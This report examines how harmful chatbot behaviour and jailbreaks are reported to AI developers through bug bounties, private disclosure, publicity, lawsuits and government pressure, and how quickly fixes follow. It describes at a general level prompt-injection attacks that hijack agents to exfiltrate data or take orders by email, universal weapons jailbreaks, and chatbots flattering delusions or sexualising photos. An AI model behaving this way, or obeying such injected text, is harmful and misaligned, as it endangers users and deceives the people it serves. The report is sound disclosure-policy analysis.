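Some of this secrecy is justified. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous could help someone kill many people, and the explanation remains dangerous after the company blocks the prompt. The same prompt may still work on a competitor's model, or on a downloadable model whose developer can't fix the copies people already have. Publishing everything after 90 days makes more sense for a flaw that leaks phone numbers than for one that produces weapons instructions.

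But the NDAs cover much more than prompts and instructions. Suppose a biologist joins OpenAI's program and finds a jailbreak, and OpenAI decides that it doesn't qualify for a reward. The biologist still can't reveal that the jailbreak exists, that OpenAI rejected it or how long OpenAI took to fix it. The biologist also has to sign the NDA before knowing what they will have to keep secret. An NDA without an end date removes the pressure that a disclosure deadline puts on a company. It may also be unclear whether the biologist can warn Google if the same prompt works on Gemini.

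Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting developers keep full prompts and harmful answers secret. Testers could still describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected developers what they found. The attorneys general who wrote to AI companies in December 2025 also wanted independent evaluators to be free to publish without a company's approval.

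The NDAs may put some people off reporting at all. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". After OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 program, a commenter on the forum Hacker News who was interested in the work called an NDA "a lot to ask". Barton-Cooper and Gleave say many jailbreakers post their findings on X instead, which is what the NDAs were meant to prevent. They don't estimate how many reports developers lose this way.

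Companies sometimes relax these terms. Anthropic had restricted what its partners could share when they used its Mythos model to find flaws in other companies' software. After critics objected that a few large companies were holding vital information, Anthropic let the partners share it with other firms, governments, journalists and the public, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Anthropic's channel for reporting cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is more open than the weapons program because Anthropic was under more outside pressure over cyberattacks, after the US government reportedly had access to the model suspended. The weapons program may also be more restrictive because nobody can recall a pathogen once it is released, whereas a company can recover from most hacks.

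### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic and a security startup called Cathedral publicly disagreed over whether Cathedral had followed the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty. Four former staffers of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. The dispute concerned Anthropic's business systems, not the behavior of its models. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that Cathedral's AI agents got in through other companies' software that Anthropic used for sales, personnel and IT. The agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models.

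Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of systems, but said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, adds Anthropic's claim that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's software. Both companies could be right about the timing if Cathedral's 12 hours covered only the approach that worked.

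*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the Washington Post's reporting, reports that Anthropic said Cathedral had not fully followed the bounty's rules, had not disclosed everything it did inside the systems and had exaggerated the risk to national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, as good security practice requires, had reported its findings through Anthropic's program and had warned the companies whose software it exploited. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Post and thought the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

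Anthropic's policies could support either position. Under the May bounty policy, testers should do only what is needed to prove that a weakness exists, and avoid deliberately reading communications. Cathedral could argue that it had to open some files to prove what an attacker could reach, while Anthropic could argue that reading Slack messages went too far. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) also excludes systems that outside suppliers run, because Anthropic can't give permission to test another company's property.

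Each side had a commercial interest in its version. Cathedral sells cybersecurity tools, so an alarming result is good advertising, while Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data. Anthropic does not appear to have sued or threatened to sue. If it had, Cathedral could have paid for a defense from the $160 million it has raised from investors. A student who got Claude to encourage self-harm would not have that kind of money, and Anthropic's bounty policy would not cover the student, because it excludes the content of Claude's responses.

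## Can harmful behavior be reported and fixed like a software bug?

Most bug bounties exclude what a chatbot says because security teams designed them for a different kind of fault. Coordinated disclosure works best when the finder can reproduce the fault, one company owns the product and can make a discrete repair, a test can show that the repair worked, and early publication would help attackers.

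The table shows whether these assumptions hold for four kinds of harm. The data leak is the one Nasr and colleagues found in ChatGPT, and the jailbreak is like the one Barton-Cooper emailed to xAI. The flattery example comes from an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The companion chatbot case resembles that of Megan Garcia's son.

| | Reproducible? | Clear owner? | Discrete fix? | Can a test confirm the fix? | Dangerous to publish early? |
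|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data leak** | Yes, with the right prompt | Yes | The developer can block the prompt, but the model still holds the data | Yes for the prompt, less so for variations | Yes |
| **Jailbreak for weapons information** | Usually | Several developers may share the flaw | A filter can block the known type | Yes, for known types | Yes, very |
| **Flattery that feeds delusions** | Only as a rate | Yes | Sometimes, by restoring an older version | Only statistically | No |
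| **Months of companion chat before a suicide** | Rarely | Sometimes split between an app and a model company | Seldom in the model, sometimes in the product | Only with long simulated conversations | No, apart from the victim's privacy |

### Reproducing the behavior

A chatbot's answers vary from one try to the next, and Longpre and colleagues point out that there is also no clear line between a model that has been exploited and one that hasn't. Investigators can often tell whether someone has broken into a server, but they have a harder time telling when a model has stopped working properly.

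A success rate largely solves the problem for data leaks and jailbreaks. Under the Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI opened in March 2026, an attacker's text must hijack a user's AI agent at least 50% of the time to qualify. This threshold screens out flukes, but it's a poor measure of danger. An attack that works 5% of the time wouldn't qualify, yet if 10,000 agents read the webpage that contains it, it would hijack about 500 of them. Chance also affects who qualifies. If an attack's true success rate is exactly 50%, a researcher who tries it 20 times has a 41% chance of seeing fewer than ten successes.

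Failures that develop gradually over a conversation are much harder to reproduce. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. An engineer who pasted only the user's last message into a new chat could see the hotline and close the report. To reproduce the failure, the engineer would need the whole conversation, the model version and perhaps the user's other conversations. According to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025), ChatGPT's ability to refer back to earlier chats makes its safeguards harder to keep consistent.

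The Washington State user who complained to the FTC counted 71 exchanges in less than an hour. Researchers have mostly tested much shorter conversations. *SPINE* (2026) measures sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, over as many as 25 turns. Earlier tests mostly used single answers or short series of objections, and one of the longer ones ran for five turns.

A conversation's length matters partly because early replies can affect later ones. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares how six models treated delusional and distressed users in matched conversations. When a model had accepted a delusional user's premises for at least four turns in a row, its score for safety interventions fell to 0.239, compared with 0.603 after equally long runs with distressed users. Going along with a user may be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another, and an engineer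 can't tell which from a single quoted reply. These results are correlations, and another AI model labeled the replies, so they don't prove that early agreement caused the later failures.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a simulation to test whether sycophantic chatbots can cause false beliefs. The simulated users weighed evidence perfectly and began undecided about a claim. Very few became convinced of something false over 100 rounds with an impartial chatbot, but more did when the chatbot was more sycophantic. A simulation can't show how often this happens to real people, but it shows how a sycophantic chatbot could mislead even a careful person.

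### Finding the owner

Someone who finds a security flaw in Apple's code knows to tell Apple, but it can be unclear whom to tell about a problem with an AI product, because one company may train the model and another may build the app. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the reporting policies of 264 AI companies. They point out that an app company may receive reports about a model it doesn't control, and that researchers may not know which model an app uses. They want app companies either to forward such reports or to say whose models they depend on. A parent is even less likely than a researcher to know whose model a companion app uses.

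When a jailbreak works on competing models, several companies are responsible for fixing it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that coordination centers label each report with the affected models, so that Meta, for instance, could subscribe to every report about its Llama 3.3 model. Responsibility was simpler in the flattery case because OpenAI had trained GPT-4o and ran it on its own service, so it could change ChatGPT for everyone.

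### Can a developer patch behavior?

Google treats bad behavior and security holes as different problems. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* explained that a security hole requires a fix, while the risk of abuse is often inherent in a product's features. Google executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) wrote in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that fixing content problems takes "long-term, model-wide safety training". OpenAI has given a similar reason for excluding such problems from its bounty program, saying in a statement quoted by Piao and colleagues that they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

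An engineer can often trace a software bug to a few lines of code and rewrite them. But a model's behavior depends on billions of numbers that the developer sets through training, and changing one behavior may change others. For example, training the model to be less agreeable with deluded users might also make it colder toward people who are grieving.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's claim as it applies to jailbreaks, arguing that developers can sometimes block a whole class of them after seeing a few examples. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on three models in *Rapid Response*. They took one example of each type of jailbreak, had a language model write many similar ones, and used these to train a filter that checks users' requests.

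Of every 1,000 jailbreaks of the same types that would have worked before, only about four still did. For altered versions that the filter hadn't seen, the figure was about 64. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

The experiment covered six types of jailbreak on models that are now old, and the filter left the models themselves unchanged. The method also assumes that the company can recognize a successful jailbreak afterwards, and outside reports would help with that. An attacker with a truly new technique might still get through. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, so a developer that blocks one type still has much left to fix.

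Even so, the stronger argument is for reporting and fixing jailbreaks one at a time. Ordinary software never becomes completely secure either, and Google still pays people to report individual security flaws. A filter that stops most uses of a known weapons jailbreak is worth having while longer-term work on the underlying problem continues.

Google's argument is stronger for flattery, although the GPT-4o update was an exception. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update validated users' doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI released it on April 25, 2025, and began restoring an earlier version three days later. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained the model's hidden instructions from before and after the change and found differences that might explain the flattery. If that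 is right, part of the repair was an edit to a short text, as discrete as many software patches.

Restoring an older version helps only if that version is better, and the older GPT-4o also showed some sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised further work on training methods, system prompts and guardrails. The company already had a written rule against sycophancy when it released the update. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted. A developer would therefore learn little about how to stop the flattery from a report that only described it.

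Changing the model is even less likely to quickly fix a harmful companion relationship. OpenAI was still working on this a year later, when *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described updates meant to detect risk that emerges gradually. The product is sometimes easier to change. Character.AI restricted open-ended chats for minors, which reduced children's exposure without requiring anyone to find out why a particular conversation went wrong.

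### Checking that a fix worked

After a security patch, the finder can rerun the attack to see whether it still works. The finder can also rerun a prompt that made a model leak data, but needs to try variations of it too. To check a fix for harmful behavior, the developer has to measure how often the model still behaves that way.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that an updated model's answers broke the company's guidelines 65% to 80% less often across several mental health topics. A security team would not consider a vulnerability fixed if a third of attacks still worked, but a reduction of this size could prevent many injuries. OpenAI based its findings on real traffic, automated tests and grading by independent clinicians. It deliberately chose difficult test cases, so their error rates don't show how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

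The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT is more than 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations. Almost one in 20 could still fail. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's estimates from real traffic because they don't have the conversations.

Outside parties can run their own tests, but detecting rare failures takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 ends badly, a tester needs about 3,000 conversations in a row with no failure. If each were as long as the Washington complainant's, that would be more than 200,000 exchanges. A family couldn't run that many, but a research group could automate them by having another model play the user. The result would then depend on how closely the simulated user resembled a real person in distress.

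### Who benefits from secrecy

Keeping a flaw secret protects people when attackers could use it, as with the ChatGPT leak or a weapons jailbreak, but it does much less for people whose chatbot flatters their delusions.

Boucher, who has reported AI failures, distinguishes acute harms, such as a data breach that leads to identity theft, from diffuse ones, such as biased output. Boucher thinks private disclosure suits acute harms, while diffuse harms benefit from public discussion because people need to compare their values. If researchers report diffuse harms only in private, a company that puts growth first can play down the problem and not fix it.

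A child's suicide doesn't fit this division, because the harm is acute but keeping the chatbot's behavior secret protects no other child. A better test is whether publication would give someone the means to hurt others. By that test, a family could immediately publish an account of what happened, leaving out details about methods of self-harm, though it would still have its own privacy to consider.

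### What the bounties accept

The developers' rules mostly follow the assumptions of software security. The table is based on the programs of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI). Details of Google's program come from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

| Developer | What the public bounty covers | Harmful answers and jailbreaks | Payment |
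|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (safety bounty) | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of company information, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks excluded. Direct paths to user harm considered case by case | Up to $7,500 |
| Anthropic | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Excluded, with an email address for reports | None for emailed reports |
| Google | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak data or steal a model | Excluded. Users should send in-product feedback | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
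| Meta | Privacy and security flaws, including extraction of training data | Excluded, with other channels for feedback | At least $500 if Meta pays |
| SpaceXAI | Verifiable, reproducible security flaws | Sent to a safety email address outside the bounty | $250 to $20,000 |

A data leak like the one Nasr and colleagues found fits Meta's rules almost exactly. OpenAI and Anthropic have separate confidential programs for weapons jailbreaks. OpenAI pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak on biological risks, and Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that could help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic also said it would accept reports from people who had only seen a biological weapons jailbreak on social media or another public forum.

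OpenAI's public program is the only one of the five that might pay for a report that ChatGPT encourages self-harm. But the finder has to show a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps", so the rules assume that a discrete fix exists. A researcher might propose that ChatGPT stop role-playing after any mention of suicide, but a parent who found alarming messages probably wouldn't know what to propose. The top reward of $7,500 is for severe, consistently reproducible problems with clear recommendations, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. DIGIT reported that the program made two awards averaging $500 in its first few days.

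Companies have practical reasons to keep the scope of their bounty programs narrow. Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) says the company received nearly 10,000 reports in 2024 and paid for nearly 600, or about 6%. If it also paid for offensive or false answers, anyone could produce a report in minutes. Programs can also limit such reports by paying little for them. *Program Scope*, from 0DIN, an independent bounty program for AI flaws, lists rewards of $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails and $15,000 for extracting its weights.

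The wider industry has similar preferences. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the 264 companies had no public reporting channel and that only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. All nine policies that mentioned access to data accepted reports of it, compared with 10 of 22 for harmful or insecure output and 3 of 11 for jailbreaks. Meta rejected some problems because no one could consistently reproduce them. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is a sensible test for a team that protects accounts, but a jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon endangers other people, and a deluded user can come to harm in their own session.

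Bias, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these companies, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such problems. The incident figures come largely from news coverage, which covers visible failures more often than security holes that companies fix quietly. Piao and colleagues still recommend that companies track content problems, even if they don't pay for reports. In the companies' defense, they point out that nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct an abusive letter, though the comparison is weak for a chatbot that writes the letter itself.

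OpenAI does not assign CVE numbers, the standard public identifiers for software vulnerabilities, to jailbreaks or other problems with a model's behavior (OpenAI, 2025). Without such a public record, a later user can't easily find out whether someone else reported the same behavior or whether the company fixed it.

### The channels left for users

Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that Google's in-product feedback captures the model version and the user's context, which engineers need to diagnose a problem. An email from a worried parent would probably lack these details. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the system and could mark an answer as "Offensive/Unsafe", but they got no acknowledgment and could not track the report. A second form, for illegal content, carried a warning that sending it did not guarantee any action. Neither form let them explain how a jailbreak worked. Google could fix much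 of this without paying for reports, by giving each one a number and a reply.

Private reporting suits data leaks and weapons jailbreaks best. Most large developers already pay for reports of leaks. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay for reports of weapons jailbreaks from experts they have accepted, but someone who finds one by accident may only be able to send an email.

Private reporting works well for flattery when a research group has measured it. If the group finds, for example, that a model endorsed a delusion in 60 of 500 test conversations, the developer can act on that finding and rerun the test after retraining. The researchers can also publish the result immediately, since it would help users more than attackers. A person who reports a single disturbing conversation can't say how often the behavior occurs, what causes it or how to fix it, but the full transcript would still be useful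 to an engineer.

Families of people harmed over months of conversation are left with the least useful channels. They can press a feedback button or write to a safety address, but none of the five developers' programs promises them an investigation or payment for the injury. If the company doesn't answer, they can file a complaint with the FTC or a state attorney general, talk to a reporter or hire a lawyer.

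## Which route gets harms fixed sooner?

Nobody appears to have followed a large set of harmful chatbot behaviors from first report to repair, so there is no direct measure of which route is fastest. Researchers have done this for software flaws, and their results suggest that companies repair flaws sooner when the public knows about them or soon will. The AI cases are few, and in most of them the company was under several kinds of pressure at once.

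### How publication affects software patches

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus. CERT/CC told vendors about flaws privately and normally published them after 45 days. SecurityFocus, which hosted the Bugtraq mailing list, also carried flaws that finders had published without waiting. The researchers could therefore compare how likely a vendor was to release a patch while a flaw was secret with how likely it was once the flaw was public.

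Publishing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. If a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day while a flaw is secret, half of such flaws would still be unpatched after about 69 days. At 2.5% a day, half would still be unpatched after about 27 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster and flaws that CERT/CC had not published more slowly, so the source of the warning seems to have mattered. The study measured how quickly vendors released patches, not whether users ended up safer.

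Such comparisons are difficult mainly because privately reported flaws may differ from public ones in other ways. Finders may be more careful to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors would hurry to fix those anyway. The 2016 blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (The Shape of Code) reanalyzed data from 2001 to 2003 that Arora and colleagues had released. In the raw figures, public flaws took longer to patch than private ones. But after using a statistical model to adjust for severity, year and type of vendor, the post concluded that private disclosure made patches take about 35% longer.

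That conclusion appears to be a misreading. In this kind of model, a positive figure for private disclosure means a higher chance of a patch each day, and so a shorter wait. The result also changes from year to year. By the model's estimates, vendors patched private reports of average-severity flaws at 2.8 times the rate of public ones in 2001, but at only 0.7 times the rate in 2003. The author also called the quality of the model very poor. The reanalysis neither overturns nor supports the finding of Arora and colleagues.

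Project Zero keeps the details of a flaw secret until a deadline, so its record is evidence of how vendors respond to the threat of publication. Schoen (2022) counted 376 flaws that the team reported under its 90-day rule from 2019 to 2021. By early 2022 vendors had fixed 351 of them, refused to fix 14 and left 11 open. The average fix took 61 days, falling from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 for those reported in 2021. Vendors met the 90-day deadline for 84% of the fixed flaws in Schoen's main comparison and used the 14-day extension for another 10%. According to Project Zero, vendors fixed 96.9% of its reported flaws in time between February 2015, when the team began offering extensions, and July 2025.

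These figures are impressive, but every report had a deadline, so there is no group without one to compare them with. The closest comparison is the researchers' experience of slow fixes before they set deadlines. Project Zero also says one vendor became 40% faster over seven years, but vendors may have improved for other reasons, and the team's choice of targets changed too. Schoen warns that Project Zero's reports may get unusually fast treatment because vendors trust them and know the team will publish. A student who sets the same deadline might wait longer.

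Even Project Zero's deadlines sometimes fail to get flaws fixed on time. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* lists three flaws in BigWave, a video component of Google's Pixel phones, that took 199 to 201 days to fix. Google missed the deadline by more than three months, although its own employees had set it.

Much of the time it takes to fix software is spent releasing the repair. Schoen found that developers of the Chrome browser took an average of 5 days to write a public patch and another 25 to release it. For WebKit, the software behind Apple's Safari, the averages were 12 and 61 days. An AI developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can skip most of the release stage because users have nothing to install. But changing a model's behavior can take much longer than writing a patch, so software patch times are a poor guide to how long it takes to fix a chatbot that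 feeds delusions.

### Eight AI cases

The table dates each problem from the first clear warning, though there were sometimes earlier signs of danger. Several of the companies may have begun work on the problem before that date.

| Route and case | First warning | Date of change | What changed | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Private report:** universal jailbreak sent to xAI | October 2025 | None known | The reporter received an automated reply | xAI may have acted without telling the reporter |
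| **Private report:** takeover of ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | Within one business day | OpenAI fixed the attack | OpenAI had invited the testers |
| **Private report:** hidden agents in ChatGPT | June 4, 2026 | June 8, 2026 | OpenAI fixed the flaw | The finder was a security company |
| **Publicity:** Kumma teddy bear | November 13, 2025 | By November 19, 2025 | FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys, but the bear was back within two weeks of the warning | OpenAI suspended FoloToy |
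| **Publicity:** Grok's sexualized images | Late December 2025 | January 9 and 14, 2026 | X limited image editing to subscribers, then restricted edits of real people | Governments blocked Grok or opened investigations |
| **Lawsuit:** Character.AI and minors | October 22, 2024 | November 25, 2025 | Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s | More lawsuits, news coverage, a Senate hearing, a federal inquiry and a proposed ban |
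| **Lawsuit:** ChatGPT and teenagers | August 26, 2025 | September 29, 2025 | OpenAI introduced parental controls | News coverage, a federal inquiry, and work that may already have been under way |
| **Government pressure:** Claude Fable 5 | June 12, 2026 | June 30, 2026 | Anthropic added a filter and announced an open reporting channel | Amazon's researchers had already found the jailbreak |

The two fastest changes followed private reports, but the only case with no known change was also reported privately. The route alone therefore can't explain how quickly a company acts.

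In the fastest case, the testers worked for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how they found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. They first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but then they combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in.

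CAISI had early access to the product and was already working with OpenAI's staff, while Barton-Cooper had no such relationship with xAI. The companies and the flaws also differ. CAISI had an attack that engineers could reproduce and that included conventional security holes. xAI received a jailbreak, which its bug bounty doesn't cover. Because the two cases differ in all these ways, we can't tell from them which difference mattered.

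Outsiders can get fairly quick repairs from OpenAI without a special invitation, at least for flaws that look like security bugs. Zenity, the security company that found the hidden-agent flaw, was not a government partner. The flaw let an attacker plant an agent that used the victim's connected accounts, took orders by email and sent the results back. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI accepted the findings within a day and fixed the flaw four days after the report. OpenAI took longer to fix ShadowLeak, an attack in which hidden text in an email made a ChatGPT research agent send private data to an attacker. Researchers at the company Radware reported it on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it by early August. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability* confirms that the report came through the company's bug bounty.

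Private reports can also improve defenses against jailbreaks if the company has agreed to work on them. From May to August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and met its staff about once a week. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI changed parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its filters. By the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts set off many warnings. But OpenAI had given the institute help that an ordinary researcher doesn't get: it provided unreleased prototypes, shared the reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off the system that would normally have banned the institute's accounts.

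#### Publicity works quickly, but not always for long

On November 13, 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published its findings about the Kumma bear, a $99 toy that used OpenAI's GPT-4o model and had discussed sexual fetishes and how to light a match. By November 19, FoloToy, the bear's Singapore maker, had withdrawn it and the company's other AI toys and begun a safety audit, according to CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). Publicity seems to have caused the withdrawal, though perhaps indirectly. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, which would have left the toymaker little choice about withdrawing the bear.

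Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy's 'Kumma' AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025) shows that the bear was back on sale by November 27. FoloToy said it had spent a week reviewing and strengthening its safeguards. Even if it did, a week is a short time to test how a toy behaves over long conversations with children. PIRG's report got the bear off the market within days, but someone would have to repeat PIRG's tests to find out whether it also made the bear safer.

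The Grok case is similar. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women and children in photographs that other people had posted. Grok often did so in public replies, so journalists could document the results without a leak or a lawsuit. On January 9, X limited these image tools to paying subscribers, who could still use them to undress people. On January 14, X said it would stop all users from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

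By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation that could end in a large fine. It is hard to say how much of the change came from embarrassment and how much from fear of regulators, who had themselves reacted to the publicity. Publicity had also failed earlier. In August 2025 The Verge reported that xAI's new video tool had produced topless clips of Taylor Swift without a request for nudity. If that report counts as the first warning, the company took five months to act rather than three weeks. The January measures did not fully work either. In the following weeks, Reuters reporters found that Grok would still sometimes sexualize photographs after they said the person had not consented.

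#### Lawsuits seldom act alone

Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s on November 25, 2025, 13 months after Megan Garcia sued. This was its most important change, but it made smaller ones sooner. On the day of the suit, it announced new protections for minors, including changes to its models and a notice after an hour of use. In December 2024, days after Jane Doe sued, it described a separate model for teenagers.

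In the meantime, more families had sued, Doe and Garcia had testified to the Senate, and in September 2025 the FTC had ordered several companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, to explain how they protect children. Character.AI announced its new limits on October 29, the day after senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Its announcement credited news reports and feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. The lawsuits may still have had an effect, since a company facing several of them would be unlikely to credit them in writing. They also produced much of the news coverage, and Doe and Garcia were both plaintiffs.

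OpenAI moved faster after the parents of Adam Raine sued on August 26, 2025. That day it said it would soon introduce parental controls, which it launched 34 days later. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress. The speed suggests that OpenAI had already considered such controls. The lawsuit may have moved the launch forward, or the company may have announced an existing plan when it needed good news.

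These controls also depend largely on parents, who have to know the controls exist and persuade their teenager to link accounts. The teenager can later unlink them. Character.AI's limits came more slowly but did not require parents to act, though they worked only if the company could tell which users were children.

#### What the government got from Anthropic

The government case is unusual because officials could take a product off the market. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what happened. The company released the model on June 9. Amazon researchers found and reported a way around its safeguards. After learning of their report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model on June 12. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and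 the government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic announced its channel for reporting cyberattack jailbreaks the same day.

This is the table's clearest link between pressure and a change in how a company handles reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave draw the same connection. Anthropic also promised to watch its main jailbreak reporting channels around the clock. But the company had its own reasons to want more reports about a powerful new model, and it might have opened the channel later even without the order.

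The case is weaker evidence that the pressure fixed a serious danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had seen the technique find only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It later found that several weaker models could do the same. The draft severity scale that Anthropic published afterwards gives the lowest grade to a jailbreak that adds nothing to attackers' existing tools. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but if it was right, the government got a minor flaw fixed very quickly. The new filter also blocked more harmless requests from programmers.

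This kind of pressure makes a company deal with whatever the government has noticed. Officials noticed a jailbreak because a large company had written a report about it, and they cared because it concerned cyberattacks. A parent's email about self-harm probably wouldn't get the same response.

#### Easy changes come first

In these cases, the difficulty of the change seems to affect how soon a harm is fixed at least as much as the route does. FoloToy could stop selling a bear in a day, and X could put a feature behind a paywall almost as quickly. OpenAI quickly undid its flattering GPT-4o update by restoring an older version. Character.AI took more than a year, but it had to give up a central part of its product for some users. This would also explain why private reports of security flaws look so effective, since they tend to concern problems that an engineer can fix without the company losing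 customers.

The table can't show which route gets harms fixed sooner because its cases are not a fair sample. When a company quietly fixes a privately reported problem, the report may never become public, and a report that the company ignores usually becomes known only if the finder complains. News stories that had no effect are easy to forget. A proper comparison would need a list of every report, including those that changed nothing.

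Nobody has yet built a complete independent clearinghouse for AI, so there is no example of that route to examine either. In software security, Project Zero normally shares its reports only with those responsible for the fix, because it has seen wider sharing under embargo lead to leaks and slower patches. A clearinghouse that told five developers about a jailbreak could have the same problems, but it would still be faster for the four that would otherwise have heard nothing.

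### Alt Security's published and private flaws

Findings from November 2026 seem at first to show that publicity works much better than private reporting. The cybersecurity firm Alt Security looked for flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced to let AI assistants use other computer systems. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that companies had released fixes for all five flaws the firm had publicly identified, but that many of the dozens more it had reported privately were still unfixed.

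The findings concern flaws in ordinary software rather than in model output. One flaw, in an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool, let the researchers get past some identity checks and carry out unauthorized operations in a test account. Three were in a tool that connects AI assistants to source code repositories, and the fifth was in Ruflo, an open-source AI platform. Alt Security's co-founder, Noa Hen, said the problems came mainly from how developers had used MCP and that no single company was to blame.

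Under coordinated disclosure, publication usually follows the repair, so a higher fix rate among published flaws doesn't show that publication caused the fixes. Suppose a firm privately reports 50 flaws to vendors, they fix five, and the firm then publishes those five. Every published flaw would have a fix and no unpublished one would, even though private reporting led to all five repairs.

This is probably what happened in at least one of Alt Security's cases. AWS announced the flaw in its tool in an October 27 bulletin, telling customers to upgrade and thanking the researcher Yuval Elbar for reporting it. The upgrade was already available when the public heard of the problem, so public pressure can't have prompted it.

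The age of the reports matters too. Alt Security used AI to speed up its search, and Elbar said part of the work took three days. A firm that finds dozens of flaws that quickly will have many recent reports, and a vendor that has had a report for a week is not ignoring it. Hen also said businesses receive so many warnings that they can't fix everything.

The bias can also run in the opposite direction. If finders publish only after a company has ignored them, the public flaws will be those at the slowest companies, and publicity will look useless. Both patterns could exist in the same data, so a simple count of fixed and unfixed flaws is weak evidence of which route gets harms fixed sooner.

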